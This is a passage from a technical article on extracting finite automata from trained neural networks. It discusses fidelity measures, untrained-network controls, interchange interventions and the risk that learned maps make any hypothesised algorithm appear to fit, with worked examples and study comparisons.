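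From this, Ahvonen and colleagues derive exactly which languages such transformers can recognise. Whether a transformer accepts a string can depend only on how many times each symbol occurs, counted up to some limit. It can therefore recognise "exactly five a's", but not "more a's than b's" or the even-1s language. They also prove that if the transformer's output is endless, it eventually repeats a loop in which no token occurs more than once.

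These results are informative about what the architecture can't do. The existence of an equivalent machine is much less informative, because limited precision guarantees one for any network, including one with random weights. If a network has 768 activations of 16 bits each at every position, a machine with one state per combination of values would have 2¹²²⁸⁸ states, a number with 3,700 digits.

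A DFA for one of these languages isn't necessarily smaller. Counting two symbols up to a limit of 8 each takes at most 9 × 9 = 81 states, but counting 50,000 different tokens in the same way could take 9⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 47,000 digits.

A similar problem affects the transformers with unique hard attention that recognise the star-free languages. Lin and Barcelo note that a program can convert any of these transformers into a finite automaton, so it can in principle check whether two of them recognise the same language. But they also cite a proof that this kind of checking is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the transformers.

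A system with very many states can still be easy to understand. A row of 100 light switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states, but each switch works independently and in the same way. The counting DFA has 9⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, but they can also be described briefly, as counts of each token up to 8. A very large automaton can explain a network if its states have a structure like this and the network's activations share it. An equivalence theorem alone doesn't establish either condition for a particular trained network.

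## How can one judge which goal a study achieves?

An extracted automaton may do the network's task, predict the network's answers, or describe how the network keeps track of what it has read. Studies seldom test all three, and terms such as "explanation" or "interpretable model" don't reliably indicate which ones they tested. The tests below that need only the network's answers come first, followed by those that need its activations.

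### Comparison with the task or with the network

A high score against the correct answers supports using the automaton in place of the network, while a high score against the network's own answers supports using it to predict the network. But if the network is nearly perfect, even a high score of the second kind can be weak evidence, because two accurate programs will agree on most strings even if they have nothing in common but the task. Suppose a network and an automaton each classify 99% of strings correctly on a yes-or-no task and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02% of strings.

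The strings that the network gets wrong are more informative. In the earlier example, a network was wrong on 10 of 1,000 strings, and three automata treated its errors differently. Splitting their agreement with the network into two figures separates them:

| Automaton | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A (corrects all 10 errors) | 100% | 0% |
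| B (copies all 10 errors) | 100% | 100% |
| C (copies all 10 and adds 10 more) | 99% | 100% |

A and C both have 99% overall fidelity, but only C would help someone looking for the network's mistakes. Readers can see this if a study reports both figures, although ten errors are too few for a precise estimate. A researcher can collect more errors by testing the network on longer strings or at an earlier stage of training. If the network made no errors on the test strings, the study can't show whether its automaton copies the network or merely does the task.

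### Longer and unusual strings

High agreement on ordinary strings may not carry over to other strings. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small transformers trained on brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified each network and checked whether the simplified version still made the same predictions. The simplified versions were not automata, but one of the simplifications was k-means clustering, which researchers also use to extract automata from recurrent networks.

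The simplifications changed how the networks' second layer used attention. Attention compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query. Friedman and colleagues either replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre or kept only the few dimensions along which these vectors varied most. They chose the clusters and dimensions using 1,000 training strings. A third simplification, one-hot attention, gave all the weight to the best-matching position and needed no data.

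A simplified network with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The researchers suggest that the simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that matter only for strings with new patterns.

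One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original network closely until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper brackets, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified network did slightly better. That improvement is an advantage if the simplified network is meant to replace the original, but a fault if it is meant to describe it. The same applies to an extracted automaton that doesn't drift on long strings when its network does.

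Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained these networks on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified networks' predictions matched the originals' less often on the other languages, especially when the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. But deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part of a network at a time.

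An average over all test strings can hide disagreement on unusual ones. If 95% of the strings are ordinary and the automaton always agrees with the network on them, it can disagree on 40% of the rest and still score 98%. A study therefore supports a claim about unusual strings only if it reports agreement on them separately and the researchers did not use strings of that kind to build the automaton.

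### A learner that never sees the activations

A program with access only to the network's answers can return the same minimal DFA as a method that reads its hidden states, so a minimised automaton is evidence only about the answers. To support a claim about the hidden states, a study needs to find something that the answers don't determine, such as the memory of the last symbol in the invented network's four-state automaton.

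A study of replacement needs a different comparison, with a program that learns an automaton directly from the training data.

### The same extraction from an untrained network

Even an automaton that depends on the activations may owe nothing to training. Consider an invented network whose hidden state is a single number h, starting at 0. On reading a symbol x, which is 0 or 1, the network replaces h with h/2 + x/2. Nobody has trained it for any task. Cutting the range from 0 to 1 into four equal intervals gives an automaton with four states:

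| Interval | Last two symbols | Next interval after a 0 | Next interval after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 00 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 10 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 01 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 11 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 |

The starting value acts as if two 0s had come before the string. If the task were to recognise strings that end in 11, a researcher who found these states in a trained network might think the network had learned them.

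*Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, explained in the early 2000s why real recurrent networks behave similarly before training. Researchers usually start with small random weights, so reading the same symbol brings any two hidden states closer together. If each step multiplies the distance between them by at most C, where C is less than 1, then r shared symbols multiply it by at most Cʳ. With C = 0.5, ten shared symbols reduce the distance at least 1,024-fold. Strings that end in the same symbols therefore produce nearby hidden states, and clustering those states groups the strings by their endings.

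Tiňo and colleagues measured how well such clusters predict the next symbol. They ran a recurrent network on a training sequence, clustered its hidden states with k-means, and counted which symbols followed each cluster. They used these counts to make a prediction for each cluster, while the network still determined how the hidden state changed. They did this before and after training the network and compared the results with Markov models, which predict the next symbol from the last few symbols alone.

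One data set recorded changes in the intensity of a laser, coded as four symbols. The other consisted of strings in which every 1 or 2 in the first half requires a matching 3 or 4 in the second half, in reverse order, like nested brackets. The score is the average surprise per symbol, which is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for giving all four symbols equal probability.

| | Laser | Nested strings |
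|---|---|---|
| Best Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters, untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters, trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Trained network itself | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, clusters from an untrained network already reduced the score from 1 to 0.17, and training lowered it by only another 0.03. On the nested strings, training closed more than four-fifths of the remaining gap to the lowest possible score, 0.477. A researcher who looked only at the trained networks would have found predictive clusters in both cases. Tiňo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every trained network with a Markov model and the clusters of the same network before training.

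The control is hardest to pass when recent symbols decide the answer. In the even-1s task, by contrast, one early symbol affects the answer however long the string is. In the invented halving network, the strings 0 and 1 lead to hidden states 0.5 apart. After ten more shared symbols, the distance is 0.0005, so the hidden states barely reflect the difference in parity. If an automaton extracted from a trained network tracks parity through long strings, training must have changed how the network updates its hidden state.

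If extraction also works well on an untrained network, there is less reason to think that training created the structure it finds. The trained network may still use that structure, since it may have learned during training to use states that were already there.

### Interventions on the proposed state

To find out whether the network uses a proposed state, researchers can change it. An interchange intervention, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it, sets part of a system to the value it would have had on a different input. For an automaton this takes two strings, a base and a source:

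1. Run the network on the beginning of the source string and record the part of the activations that, according to the hypothesis, holds the state.
2. Run the network on the beginning of the base string, overwrite the same part with the recorded value, and let the network read the rest of the base string.
3. Put the automaton in the state it reaches after the beginning of the source string, and let it read the rest of the base string too.

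Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the automaton then give the same answer.

In the invented network for the even-1s task, the first coordinate of the hidden state carries the parity and the second records the last symbol. The table tests two hypotheses about where the parity is, one for each coordinate:

| Base begins | Source begins | Rest of base | Automaton | First coordinate replaced | Second coordinate replaced |
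|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | reject | reject | accept |
| 0 | 101 | 1 | reject | reject | reject |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | accept | accept | accept |

In the first row, the source 11 leaves the automaton in E, and the final 1 takes it to O, so it rejects. Replacing the first coordinate makes the network reject too, but it still accepts 101 if we replace the second.

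The first coordinate scores 100% (4 out of 4). The second scores 50% although it has nothing to do with parity, because the base and the source have the same parity in the last two rows, so the answer didn't need to change. A study should therefore report the score on pairs where the automaton predicts a different answer after the swap. The first two rows are such pairs, and on them the first coordinate scores 100% and the second scores 0%.

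Interventions also clarify what it means for a network to represent a state. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria: part of the system carries information about a property, the system uses that information in the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The first coordinate meets all three. If it drifted above 0.5 during a long run of 0s, it would misrepresent the parity and cause a wrong answer. The second coordinate carries information about the last symbol, but the network never uses that information to answer.

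### Markovian Circuit Tracing

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) combined several of these tests in one experiment on transformers. The training data came from a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. The probabilities of moving between states stayed fixed, but the amount each symbol reveals about the state varied. The first state emits its most common symbol with probability 0.78 in the easy version, 0.45 in the medium version, and 0.24 in the hard version.

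X trained a two-layer transformer on each version with five random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. All the models came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor on validation data. (A nat is a unit of surprise based on natural logarithms.) The extraction then had four steps:

1. Collect activations from one place in the network and group them into four clusters with k-means.
2. Match each cluster to one of the true states, using the known state sequences.
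3. Run the network on new sequences and count how often each cluster follows each other cluster.
4. Compare these frequencies with the true transition probabilities.

The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p · ln(p/q) over the possible next states, averaged over the four current states, where p is the true probability and q the recovered one. It is 0 when the two always match, and would be about 0.37 if every next state were given a probability of 25%.

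| Transition error | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained, cluster labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Clusters of the last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |

In the easy version, the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one, and the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.32). Without the second row, this version would look like the greatest success. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where it reduced the error by 0.049 on average. In the hard version, the clusters gave no better transitions than random states, although the models predicted symbols nearly as well as possible.

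In the last row, clusters of the last four symbols gave terrible transitions, but this is weak evidence that the network holds information missing from those symbols. X also trained probes to recover the belief state, and in every version a probe given only the last four symbols did at least as well as one given the trained activations. The clustering must therefore have missed information that was in those symbols. An untrained network also did about as well as the trained one at predicting the belief state, so a successful probe for beliefs is not, by itself, evidence that a network learned to track them.

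X then tested the clusters with two interventions. In state forcing, the average activation of one cluster replaced the network's activation at position 12. X compared the resulting prediction with the true symbol probabilities of the matching state, again using Kullback-Leibler divergence:

| Distance from the target state's probabilities | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
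| Average of the right cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Average of a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, only the cluster for the right state moved the prediction towards the target. In the hard version, a cluster for a wrong state worked just as well.

The network may never produce an activation equal to the average, so X also swapped in real activations from other sequences. In the easy version, a swap between different clusters changed the prediction 27 times as much as a swap within one cluster. The ratio was about 11 in the medium version and 3 in the hard one. Any clustering should show some of this difference, because activations in the same cluster are closer together and a smaller change usually has a smaller effect. A stricter test would compare swaps of equal size within and between clusters.

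Both interventions measured only the prediction at the position where X changed the activation, so neither tested the automaton's transitions. If the clusters worked like the states of an automaton, forcing a state at position 12 should also change the states that follow, according to the transition probabilities. A transformer may not work this way, since later positions can recompute what they need from the earlier symbols.

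The study has other limits, most of which X acknowledges. The models were small, five seeds support only weak statistical conclusions, and the interventions covered only one place in the network and one position. K-means received the true number of states, and matching the clusters required the true state sequences. X added the untrained and four-symbol transition controls after the main experiment, along with a repetition using different transition probabilities, which showed the same decline from easy to hard. The results don't support claims about language models trained on ordinary text, but they show how much an untrained control can change the interpretation of a good score.

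### Can any automaton be made to fit?

To intervene on a network's state, researchers need a hypothesis about which part of the activations encodes it. In a real network this is rarely a single coordinate, so researchers often train a map that transforms the activations into new variables and intervene on those. If the map is unconstrained, it may itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

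*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can pass the intervention test on any network that does the task. The proof's other main conditions are that different inputs always lead to different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly, such a map can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select new activations that produce the required answer.

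The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Ann and Ben went to a shop and that Ben gave a bag to someone, and it has to name Ann. The experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. With non-linear maps, the interventions succeeded perfectly on models of every size with random weights. With simple linear maps, their success depended much more closely on how well the model had learned the task, and it was near perfect only on the largest model at the end of training.

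There are three main replies:

- **Restrict the maps.** Geiger and colleagues accept that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed maps. In one of their examples, rotating the activations was enough to reveal the algorithm. But a restriction to linear maps assumes that networks store states linearly, and they cite small recurrent networks that don't.
- **Test the map on new kinds of input.** The theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that it works on inputs outside its training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names it had not met in training, it failed. It did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed it.
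- **Train the same kind of map on an untrained network.** If it scores 80% there, only the improvement above 80% can be evidence of what the trained network learned.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear restriction isn't always enough. A linear map can connect a direction that only records something about the input with another that controls the output. The intervention then succeeds even though the network never connects the two directions.

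The invented network for the even-1s task can illustrate this. The faulty automaton from the earlier k-means example accepts every string that doesn't end in 1. Let u be the second coordinate of the hidden state, which records the last symbol, and let w be the first coordinate minus the second. An intervention replaces u and keeps w fixed, so it moves both coordinates by the same amount. After the string 1, the hidden state is (0.9, 0.8), so u is 0.8 and w is 0.1. After 10, u is 0.2. Putting this value into the run on 1 changes the hidden state to (0.3, 0.2), and the network accepts, as the faulty automaton predicts. By parity, it should still reject, since both strings contain one 1.

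The same trick works for every pair of hidden states in the original example whose last symbols differ. The faulty automaton agrees with the network on only half of ordinary strings, so a simpler test would expose it. The danger is greater when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers.

*Parasite Features* reports such a case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The proposed algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. Replacing its value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear map that made many such interventions succeed. But when they removed the two dimensions it used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, so it hardly needed them, though the researchers caution that a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part. When they moved activations within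 these two dimensions, they also found that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a comparison case, where a model made verbs agree with singular or plural subjects, the two directions lined up.

Researchers disagree about how often such results are misleading. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that interventions on learned directions can create "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under that paper's definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the interventions were trained and evaluated. Whichever side is right, removing the proposed state is a useful additional test. If the network does equally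 well without it, a successful swap is weak evidence that the network normally uses it.

### Is usefulness the right test of understanding?

One could also judge the automaton by whether it is useful, without settling what is really inside the network. Geiger and colleagues come close to this view. They take explaining something to mean finding what makes a difference to it, being able to say what would happen if things were different, and gaining some control over it. They argue that debates about computation and representation are best pursued in connection with prediction and generalisation.

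This view can also justify preferring a less faithful automaton. The network discussed earlier made a single error on the even-1s task, which raised the size of a matching automaton from two states to 23. The two-state automaton mispredicts the network's answer on that string, but it is easier to use and identifies that answer as an error. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may be more fruitful for prediction, and that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a description that fits less perfectly.

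However, a finding can be useful without correctly describing the network. Researchers can use the directions found in Llama to change its answer to a sum, even though the model barely uses them to add. Weiss and colleagues' search for errors in the email network was also useful, although the automaton being checked hardly described the network.

These examples weaken the case for using usefulness in general as a test more than the case for using prediction. If an automaton predicts what the network will do on new kinds of string, and after interventions that weren't used to build it, its success is hard to explain unless it has captured something about the network. Accuracy on the task, efficiency and the ability to steer the output don't provide the same evidence. Even good predictions of the network's answers don't establish which states it has, and that matters to anyone who wants to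 repair it.

### Five studies compared

The table applies the tests to five studies described earlier. A dash means the test played no part in the result. Van Rossem and Saxe's result depends less on interventions than the others would, because they treated the whole hidden state of a recurrent network as its state, and the hidden state is all that such a network carries forward.

| Study | Automaton or hypothesis compared with | Longer or unusual strings | Learner without activations | Untrained network | Intervention | Goal achieved |
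|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omlin and Giles | the task | yes, up to length 1,000 | – | – | – | replacing the network |
| Weiss and colleagues | the network's answers | yes, including counterexamples | as good on simple languages, worse on brackets | – | – | finding the network's errors |
| Muškardin and colleagues | the network's answers | – | the method is itself such a learner | – | – | replacing the network at lower cost |
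| Van Rossem and Saxe | the network's hidden states | yes, up to length 10,000 | would miss the redundant states | yes, by following training from the start | – | explaining which pasts the network keeps apart |
| Li and colleagues | the network's activations | yes, the models failed beyond the training length | would miss the difference between methods | – | yes | explaining a computation that the smallest automaton leaves out |
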